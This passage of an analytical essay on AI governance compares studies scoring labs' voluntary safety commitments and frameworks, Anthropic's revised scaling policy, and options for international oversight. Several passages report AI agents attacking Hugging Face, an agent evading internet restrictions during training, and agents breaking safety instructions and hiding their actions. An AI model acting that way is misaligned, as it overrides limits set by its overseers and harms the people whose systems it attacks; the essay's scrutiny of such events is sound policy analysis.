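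The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Scores varied even more between commitments than between those two groups:

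| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on problems such as climate change | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The top score, for watermarks, is somewhat inflated because half the companies don't make models that produce sound or images and so got most of their points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

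At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The paper gives two averages for this commitment, 17% and 23%, which differ only in whether Palantir gets no marks or full marks.) A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept the commitment, which is much weaker than finding a broken promise. They counted only what companies had published, and the companies had promised to publish information under just one of the eight commitments. The zeros seem to fit what the critics predicted, since good security is expensive and outsiders can't see it. But companies may also have published little because describing their defences in detail helps attackers.

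The red-teaming score is more worrying, because a company that has tested its models for dangerous abilities has good reason to say so. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks listed in the White House text. They were also the only companies that could show they shared non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US institute. Some of the low scores are understandable, because several signatories largely use other companies' models, and parts of a list written for frontier labs made little sense for them.

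The scores can also be too high. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although encryption makes some abuse on its platforms impossible to detect. Companies assessed themselves even more generously. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing public documents, and Salesforce took credit for rewarding people who find security flaws, without specifying that the rewards covered flaws in its AI systems.

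We also can't tell from the study how much the commitments changed what companies did. OpenAI had published system cards for GPT-4 and DALL-E 2 before it promised the White House that it would publish reports, so it would probably have published one for DALL-E 3 anyway.

One promise in OpenAI's October 2023 update was much more precise than anything on the White House list. The company planned to give its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In May 2024 both of its leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised share. The 20% figure made the promise easier to check, but only for people who could see how OpenAI allocated its computing power.

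### Scoring the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 contained one promise that anyone could easily check. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Late in 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to do so, including all three companies from mainland China.

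In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) named six companies that signed the commitments at Seoul but hadn't published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. They didn't mention IBM and Samsung, which also signed and aren't among the 12 companies whose frameworks they found, so the total appears to be eight. Secrecy doesn't excuse any of these companies, because they had promised to publish.

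Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI then graded the 12 frameworks that did exist. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, how it measures them, what it does about them, and who inside the company makes and checks the decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving a firm "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". The researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades, and called the result an aspirational benchmark.

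The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. Although the scoring compares a young industry with a mature one, a company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying the best existing practice from its peers on every criterion. Some of the best practices came from smaller companies. G42, for example, commits to an external audit every year and has a management committee for AI risk, which almost none of the others have.

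Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps such as pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to their competitors', which would let them become more dangerous whenever their competitors did, without breaking their commitments.

These scores cover only what companies wrote down, so a company can score well by promising a lot and doing little. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document for publishing them. An earlier draft of the framework also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, released in August, didn't contain them, much as critics of voluntary promises would expect.

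The table compares the two studies for the eight companies that appear in both and have frontier frameworks:

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

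The scores in the second column are lower mostly because the marking was stricter. Wang and colleagues gave full credit for meeting what they considered the minimum, while Stelling and colleagues required something close to nuclear safety standards. Both groups put OpenAI and Anthropic clearly ahead and Cohere last.

Assessors disagree more about the companies in between. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a website that rates the labs, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also rates Google DeepMind above Meta. These last two assessments include safety research and other conduct, where Google DeepMind does better. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, in which Meta describes possible disasters in more detail and Google DeepMind often leaves itself room to decide later. The broader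 assessments probably deserve more weight in judging which lab is safer, but Stelling and colleagues' scores are the better measure of how firmly each lab has committed itself. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third in Stelling and colleagues' ranking, though the researchers disclosed this.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known promise from its framework, which had scored highest. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable, so Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

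Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, split the old promises into two lists. The first contains things Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, including most of the demanding safeguards for future models. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

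The company still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which for now means one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
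- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety. It will then delay until it does at least as well as they do.

Suppose instead that three labs are a few months apart and one of them is careless. Anthropic has no significant lead, and its competitors aren't all safe, so neither promise applies. This is a fairly plausible scenario for a race between labs.

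Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen.

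Anthropic gave other reasons in its announcement. Thresholds had proved much blurrier than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the security its strictest levels might require was beyond any single company. The think tank RAND has described a standard for stopping the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

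Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, a research organisation, set out their objections in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and they thought that removing it made such a release more likely. A real pause would also have been a credible warning. Anthropic can now release a model even after publishing a report that concludes the risk is unacceptably high, and such a report would attract much less attention than a pause. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and they may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. Williams and Freund added that a company that believes only collective action will work should be pushing harder for regulation.

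They came to accept the change because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise that it wouldn't keep. From the second version of the policy, the old pledge had also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though people could easily get the impression that it was binding itself.

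At least one critic had made this point before the change. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and long-term benefit* announced the original policy on the forum LessWrong. In a review posted under it, a reader called Anthropic's presentation misleading in practice because the policy didn't strictly require a pause.

This defence is accurate but not very reassuring. If the pledge was always conditional, Anthropic let many people believe otherwise for more than two years, including people deciding how much regulation the industry needed. Anthropic had made the strongest promise, and it now explains the change with the critics' argument about free riding. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the promise to stop that Anthropic made at Seoul, though the company could correctly reply that it chooses its own thresholds.

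In exchange, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including the internal models that it thinks pose significant extra risk. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. But most of the time Anthropic assesses its own work, because an outside review of a risk report is compulsory only when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from it that readers can't judge its conclusions.

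Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through four more versions between 2 April and 8 July. Frequent updates make it harder for a government to rely on any particular sentence in the policy, though they are reasonable when the technology changes this fast, and Anthropic's public log of versions helps.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

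On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI responded by pausing training and testing of its most capable models, and any work in which they used tools. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters, it then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its best model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

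OpenAI held back a finished product without being ordered to by any outside body, even though doing so is expensive and its rivals were still releasing models. So the strongest version of the critics' argument, that competition makes it impossible for one lab to stop alone, is wrong.

A safety framework should make a company stop before its models hurt anybody, but most of these pauses came after models had broken into other people's computers. Pausing after an incident deserves some credit, but any sensible company would do it, if only to avoid lawsuits and bad press. The companies also decided for themselves how long to stop and what counted as fixed. The shelved release is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

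Anthropic and OpenAI are both hard to judge by their documents. Anthropic stopped some of its training after dropping its promise to stop, and OpenAI did more than most frameworks would have required. Their behaviour in 2026 seems to have depended more on what had just gone wrong than on what they had promised.

### The chemical industry's experience

Researchers have studied voluntary promises in other industries for much longer. The best-known case is Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association started in 1989. The industry had a terrible reputation, partly because a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose such codes in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

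King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members of the programme with chemical companies that hadn't joined. Lenox said the sample was 1,500 companies and that he and King had adjusted for differences in plant size and products, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The adjustment matters because a large pesticide factory will pollute more than a small soap factory, however careful its managers are.

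Members improved no faster than the others and, if anything, more slowly. Joining required little of a company, and the association didn't punish members who ignored the codes, so a dirty company could join for the good publicity. King and Lenox concluded that it is difficult for an industry to regulate itself effectively without explicit sanctions.

Much of this applies to AI. The White House commitments were also easy to sign, came from an industry that wanted the public's trust, and carried no penalties for breaking them. But AI has only a handful of leading labs, and journalists watch all of them. OpenAI's failures make the news around the world, whereas a mid-sized chemical company could quietly ignore its code for years. This scrutiny should make promises somewhat more effective in AI.

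The other big difference, which points the opposite way, is in the available data. King and Lenox could compare companies because American law requires chemical plants to report how much toxic material they release each year. Nobody collects equivalent figures from AI labs, so Wang and colleagues had to search company websites. If AI companies were free riding as badly as the chemical companies were, researchers would struggle to detect it with a similar study.

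The version of Responsible Care that King and Lenox studied didn't have the mandatory compliance and auditing that the trade magazine Chemical Processing later praised. Their result is therefore a good argument for adding sanctions and auditors to a code, but a weaker argument against having a code. The external auditors in the White House Accord are a step toward such enforcement, though each lab will choose its own auditor.

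### How a promise gains legal force

Altman told Axios in September 2026 that, when he first testified in 2023, he thought the US Congress would establish a "basic framework" for advanced AI (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). Congress still hadn't done so, which he attributed to the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do big things.

He may well be sincere, though lobbying like OpenAI's in Brussels also slows legislatures. The Trump administration has a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release, which can give officials access for up to 30 days. OpenAI put Astra through it. But the framework is voluntary and the White House doesn't plan to publish it, so the public can't check whether a company has followed it.

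A company's promise can still acquire legal force in several ways.

#### Consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public. If a lab advertises that outside experts test every model before release but skips the tests, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. This power is decades old, applies to nearly any company that sells to Americans, and does not depend on Congress passing an AI law. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs.

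The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order prohibiting further deception, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. The fines can be very large. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier order on privacy.

However, the FTC's power to act against deceptive statements is poorly suited to most of the promises in the joint texts. The agency has to show that a statement would mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to them. "We prioritise research on societal risks" is too vague to meet that test, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets may not care how a lab tests its models for biological weapons risks. A company that openly changes its policy, as Anthropic did, hasn't deceived anyone about what it will do next.

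#### The EU's code of practice

The EU went furthest towards turning the promises into legal duties. The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce serious risks from them and to report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines, though companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

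The Act describes these duties in general terms, and a code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. A company can sign the code to show that it is complying with the Act. It must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria, as Stelling and colleagues noted. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

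The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. So the EU has a form of the penalty that the joint texts lack, at least for models sold there.

#### California and New York

Besides setting a deadline for incident reports, California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover models that a company uses only internally. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but the state's attorney general has to seek the fine in court. Stelling and colleagues cautioned that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation, and vague frameworks will make that harder to settle.

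The fine is also less than 1% of what GPT-4 cost to train, so a lab about to release a comparable model might reasonably regard it as a minor expense. The lab would probably worry more about the publicity from a lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers large developers. They must publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much stricter deadline than California's 15 days for most reports. The 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

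| Route | What becomes enforceable | Against whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Public claims that would mislead customers | Nearly any company selling to Americans | Already in force |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in the EU | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 |
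| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and following it | Large frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publishing safety protocols, reporting incidents within 72 hours | Large frontier developers | January 2027 |

#### Who writes the promise

California can punish a company for breaking its own framework, but the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A lab that expects to miss one of its standards can therefore lower the standard first. This kind of law also exposes a careful company that promises a lot to more legal risk than a careless one that promises little, which gives the careful company a reason to make its next framework vaguer.

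In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The pledge to pause, which it dropped two months later, was in the voluntary policy.

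## What a global framework could consist of

The EU, California and New York can each punish a lab under their own laws, but no global body has that power. People who want a global framework disagree about whether one should. Some want a panel of scientists, while others want an agency that could inspect data centres and order a company to keep its model off the market.

It helps to distinguish a framework's functions, the jobs that need doing, from its forms, the kinds of organisation that could do them. One organisation can do several jobs. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear sites and keeps a bank of reactor fuel for countries that need it. Several organisations can also share one job. In aviation, an international body sets safety standards and national authorities enforce them.

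Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions and grouped them into four possible institutions. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The two lists overlap a lot and come down to roughly six functions:

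1. Building scientific consensus. Experts establish what is known, such as whether current models can help an amateur make a biological weapon.
2. Setting standards. Governments or engineers agree how to test for that ability and what safeguards a developer should have.
3. Warning of incidents. A country that discovers a dangerous failure tells the others in time for them to protect themselves.
4. Checking compliance. Somebody finds out whether states and companies are doing what they agreed to do.
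5. Enforcing limits. Somebody can stop a developer, or penalise a state that lets the developer carry on.
6. Sharing benefits. Countries that can't build advanced AI get access to it, sometimes in return for accepting the rules.

A framework doesn't necessarily need new organisations for these jobs. Maas and Villalobos pointed out that states now tend to extend existing bodies and rules to new problems, and that the United States has come to prefer non-binding agreements to treaties. Creating a new agency would go against both trends.

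### A scientific panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses research that other scientists have published and does none of its own. For one recent assessment, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. Governments go through the key documents line by line, but any change they request must be consistent with the scientists' full report. The IPCC also avoids recommending policies, so two governments that disagree about carbon taxes can still accept the same temperature figures.

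An AI panel would do the same for questions such as how well models can deceive their testers. It couldn't make a government act, but a minister would find it harder to dismiss a danger that scientists from their own country had helped document.

The comparison with climate science is weakest on evidence, because the company that built a frontier model holds the best information about it, whereas anyone can measure the temperature of the sea. Climate scientists also had a head start. Roberts, a critic whom Maas and Villalobos cite, noted that almost two decades of international assessments came before the IPCC.

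Speed is another problem, because the IPCC takes several years to complete each full assessment, and a frontier model can be out of date within a year. Kemp and others suggested a full AI assessment every three years, with quick reports on urgent issues in between. Ho and colleagues doubted that a panel with broad political representation would reach consensus effectively, and thought less formal groups of advisers might suit such a fast-moving subject.

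### A joint laboratory

At CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, European states pool money to build particle accelerators that none of them would build alone. People who propose a "CERN for AI" want one of two quite different things.

Some people want a shared laboratory for safety research. Ho and colleagues described an AI Safety Project with a lot of computing power, good engineers and access to the companies' models. Sharing a laboratory would get around each company's temptation to free-ride on the others' safety research.

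Others propose developing the AI itself jointly. The open-source group LAION called for a shared facility with at least 100,000 of the best chips. Andrea Miotti proposed a consortium that would run the world's only advanced AI facility, while a global moratorium stopped everyone else from training systems above a set amount of computation. The consortium would share its breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. His plan resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international authority with a monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal. Daniel Dewey suggested a similar monopoly for AI but admitted that it might be politically intractable.

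A joint AI laboratory would need to be far more secretive than CERN, which can publish its results because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be used to make weapons or fortunes. A frontier model is worth billions, and anyone who copies its weights has the whole model. Even with that secrecy, companies might refuse to hand over their newest models. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies doing the dangerous work. Kaushik and Korda objected to any crash programme of this kind on the grounds that researchers don't agree on what making AI safe would mean.

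A joint body could also share the benefits of AI. Ho and colleagues described an organisation that would buy or develop AI for people poorly served by the market, such as speakers of less common languages. It would be patterned on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries. Unlike a measles vaccine, though, a general-purpose model can also be used to do harm, since it can find a security hole for a hospital or for the gang attacking it. Many poor countries also lack the electricity, internet access and trained people to make much use of a model, even a cheap one.

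### An inspecting agency

On 22 May 2023, during Altman's tour, he and two other OpenAI leaders published the best-known proposal for an inspecting agency. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said the world would probably end up needing "something like an IAEA" for any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and test whether systems met safety standards. It could also restrict how widely a company deployed a model and set the level of security around it.

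Altman and his co-authors imagined building up to such an agency in stages. Companies would start by voluntarily following some of the rules it might one day impose, and then individual countries would adopt them. In late 2026, at least the EU and California were roughly at the second stage.

The proposal would also have exempted models below the threshold from licences and audits. According to the proposal, the systems of 2023 carried risks similar to those of other internet technologies, so the agency would not have regulated anything that OpenAI was selling. Each country would also have decided for itself what an AI may say, which was sensible because governments may agree about biological weapons even if they disagree about free speech.

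The IAEA's history is less encouraging than people who invoke it tend to assume. States founded the agency in 1957, but it had no safeguards document, the basis for its inspections, until 1961. It took on its leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons after the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968. It gained much stronger powers of verification in 1997, 40 years after its founding, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long. Quartz noted that North Korea joined the agency in 1974, later expelled the inspectors and left in 1994. North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons.

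Nuclear material is also unusually easy to control because it is rare, heavy and radioactive. A state that gives some away no longer has it, whereas someone can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive. Kaushik and Korda compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to "regulating the concept of nuclear fission itself". OpenAI's threshold partly addresses their concern because it would exempt most AI, but someone still has to set it at the right level.

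Maas and Villalobos collected other objections from critics. Drexel and Depp thought that states would find such intense oversight too difficult to negotiate, even if the technical side worked. Howard feared that central control over frontier systems would entrench already powerful labs. Stewart thought people were copying the wrong part of the IAEA, and preferred its advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country is to regulate its nuclear programme. A similar mission for AI would be much easier to agree on, but it could only give advice.

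### Certifying countries

A government that hosts a frontier lab won't want foreign inspectors reading the lab's secrets. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed a scheme to avoid this. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum standards for regulating frontier AI.
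2. Each state passes laws that meet the standards and sets up its own regulator, which deals with the companies.
3. The organisation checks whether the laws and the regulator are good enough, and certifies the country if they are.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, or that companies made with it. They may also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.

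The fourth step addresses a common weakness of international rules. When a state breaks one, each of the others has a reason to leave sanctions to somebody else, because sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them. Trager and colleagues suggested making the trade ban a condition of certification, so that every member would already have it in law. States would then have to act together to avoid punishing a violator. A poor country could join cheaply, because the organisation would offer to monitor companies on its behalf.

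The model has worked fairly well elsewhere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and checks whether national authorities apply them, and countries can keep out aircraft from places that don't apply them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering, has its members review each other's laws. Ho and colleagues noted that many states outside the FATF also follow its standards because they think it is in their interest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the FATF's ability to harmonise national rules without a formal treaty as another attraction.

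But an aeroplane has to land, and officials at the airport can see where it came from. If a Japanese carmaker wrote its braking software with a model from an uncertified country, a customs officer in Rotterdam couldn't tell by looking at the car. The FATF relies on banks as intermediaries that can refuse to move criminals' money. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, a company that trains a model on its own computers doesn't have to go through such an intermediary.

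The threat of exclusion also depends on which countries stay out. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). A ban on AI from uncertified countries would put pressure on Belgium if it stayed out. If the United States stayed out, a similar ban would require members to give up most of the best models and many of the products made with them, and I doubt that even the most committed signatories of the Call for Control would do that for long.

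Trager and colleagues excluded military and intelligence AI built by states from their proposal because they expected arms control to be slow and difficult. This made the proposal more realistic, but an army could still train a model that the regulator had forbidden a company to release.

### A treaty that limits or halts development

All of these forms let development continue. Some researchers think it should stop, at least for systems far more capable than people, and a few have drafted treaties to stop it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

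In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, published a fuller draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives example wording with commentary on each part. MIRI admitted that many of the numerical thresholds were guesses that needed further study. It also expected that, in practice, states would split the contents between several agreements and might leave technical details out of the main text. Under the NPT, for example, each country settles the details of inspections separately with the IAEA. This would suit AI well, because governments could change a threshold without ratifying the whole treaty again.

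*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) quotes a related treaty text whose first article bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, or trying to. Each party must prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, parties must also forbid activities that "materially advance" towards it. They must help, or at least not obstruct, other parties' reasonable measures to prevent such development in countries that haven't joined.

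The ban on activities that advance towards superintelligence is necessary if the drafters are right about the danger, because a treaty covering only the finished system would apply too late. But the boundary would be very hard to draw. A better way of training a medical model might also bring superintelligence closer, and someone would have to decide whether to forbid it.

Past treaties have a mixed record. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states destroyed their declared stockpiles while inspectors watched. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans a whole class of weapons, but its members have never agreed on a way to verify it. Under the NPT, most countries renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager argued that a similar bargain could work for AI, because a country that is hopelessly behind has little to gain from racing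 and may prefer a share of the leader's technology. Most countries are that far behind, but China probably isn't, because its companies build leading models.

Chemical weapons were also easier to give up, because most armies could manage without them and no large industry depended on selling them. A halt to AI development, by contrast, would stop some of the world's richest companies from improving their main product.

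OpenAI rejected a halt in its May 2023 proposal. It argued that superintelligence was getting cheaper to build every year and the number of developers was rising, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but a halt would be difficult to enforce, and the inspection agency it proposed would face a milder version of the same problem.

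The argument for a treaty also has a gap. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Most of that case is about why superintelligence would be catastrophic. The book argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that states must adopt it now, although the case for the treaty depends on both claims. I think this criticism is fair. Someone could find the danger convincing and still prefer certification, or want the treaty ready but not yet in force.

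### One dangerous model under three frameworks

Suppose states have agreed that a model crosses the danger threshold if it can guide an amateur through making a lethal virus. A lab in Japan tests its newest model and finds that it can.

If the world has only a scientific panel, the lab doesn't have to tell the panel anything. The panel's experts may hear about the model from the lab's own publications, the Japanese government or the news. The experts decide whether the evidence is good enough to write about, and their report might reach every government a couple of months later. They can't give orders, so the lab and the Japanese government decide what happens to the model.

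Under certification, the lab tells Japan's regulator, because the law that earned Japan its certificate requires it to. The regulator decides what to do and can order the lab not to release the model. The international organisation checks whether the regulator acted properly and has no dealings with the lab. If the regulator knowingly failed to act, the organisation can withdraw Japan's certificate, and other countries then stop buying Japanese products that rely on AI. Because this would severely punish thousands of companies that did nothing wrong, Japan's government has good reason to make sure its regulator acts properly, but the organisation also has good reason to hesitate before withdrawing the certificate.

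With an agency like the one OpenAI proposed, the lab reports the problem to the agency directly, or inspectors discover it. The agency decides how dangerous the model is, and can forbid the lab to release it or require better security around the weights. OpenAI didn't explain what would happen if the lab refused. The IAEA can refer a state's violation to the UN Security Council, which may then impose sanctions.

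If the lab were in California, the panel would write the same report, but withdrawing the American certificate would require the other members to give up American AI. The agency could refer the matter to the Security Council, but the United States could veto any action there, as China could if the lab were in Shanghai. Both schemes therefore have the least power over the United States and China, the two countries that matter most.

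Under a treaty like MIRI's, the lab should not have been able to train a model that powerful, so the discovery would probably mean someone had already broken the treaty.

### The scientific bodies of 2026

States have made more progress on building scientific consensus than on the other five functions. They have set up two bodies for it, and Yoshua Bengio helps lead both.

The older one, chaired by Bengio, produces the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Asked in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 what had changed since the previous year's edition, Bengio singled out AI agents that can work for long periods, use passwords and the internet, and interact with each other, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Within five months, OpenAI's agents had done all of these things while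 attacking Hugging Face. The scientists had identified the right danger, but no international body was responsible for acting on it.

The newer one is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of UN advisers proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC. The General Assembly established it in August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, and Bengio chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel finished a preliminary report in three months and sent it to all 193 member states on 1 July 2026. Ressa said the report included only findings with broad scientific support. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* reports that a fuller version is due in 2027.

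The preliminary report confirmed the main weakness in the comparison with the IPCC. Many countries can't assess advanced AI systems themselves, and existing safety tools often depend on limited testing data that companies choose to disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

On 21 September, the day of the Call for Control, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face attack. It appeared a little over two months after the attack became public, which is very fast for a UN body and close to the quick reports that Kemp and others had in mind. The panel found that the three conditions researchers had long associated with loss of control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts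 with what people want), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel took the immediate lesson to be that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when one might happen, and it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable. It made no recommendations, but described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar risks. The panel relied on evidence that others had gathered, including disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR's investigation and other research. It would have had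 very little to assess if the companies had disclosed nothing.

The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which is broader than the International AI Safety Report's definition. The Hugging Face agents could arguably meet the panel's definition during the attack, but they clearly don't meet the report's, because people did stop them. Bengio was involved in both, so the difference is unlikely to reflect a deep disagreement. But it would matter a great deal if states ever made loss of control the trigger for a legal duty.

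### The UN Dialogue and the network of institutes

The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which covers only civilian AI and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 4,000 people took part and 170 countries sent representatives (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Every government had an equal seat, which developing countries rarely get when rich countries discuss AI.

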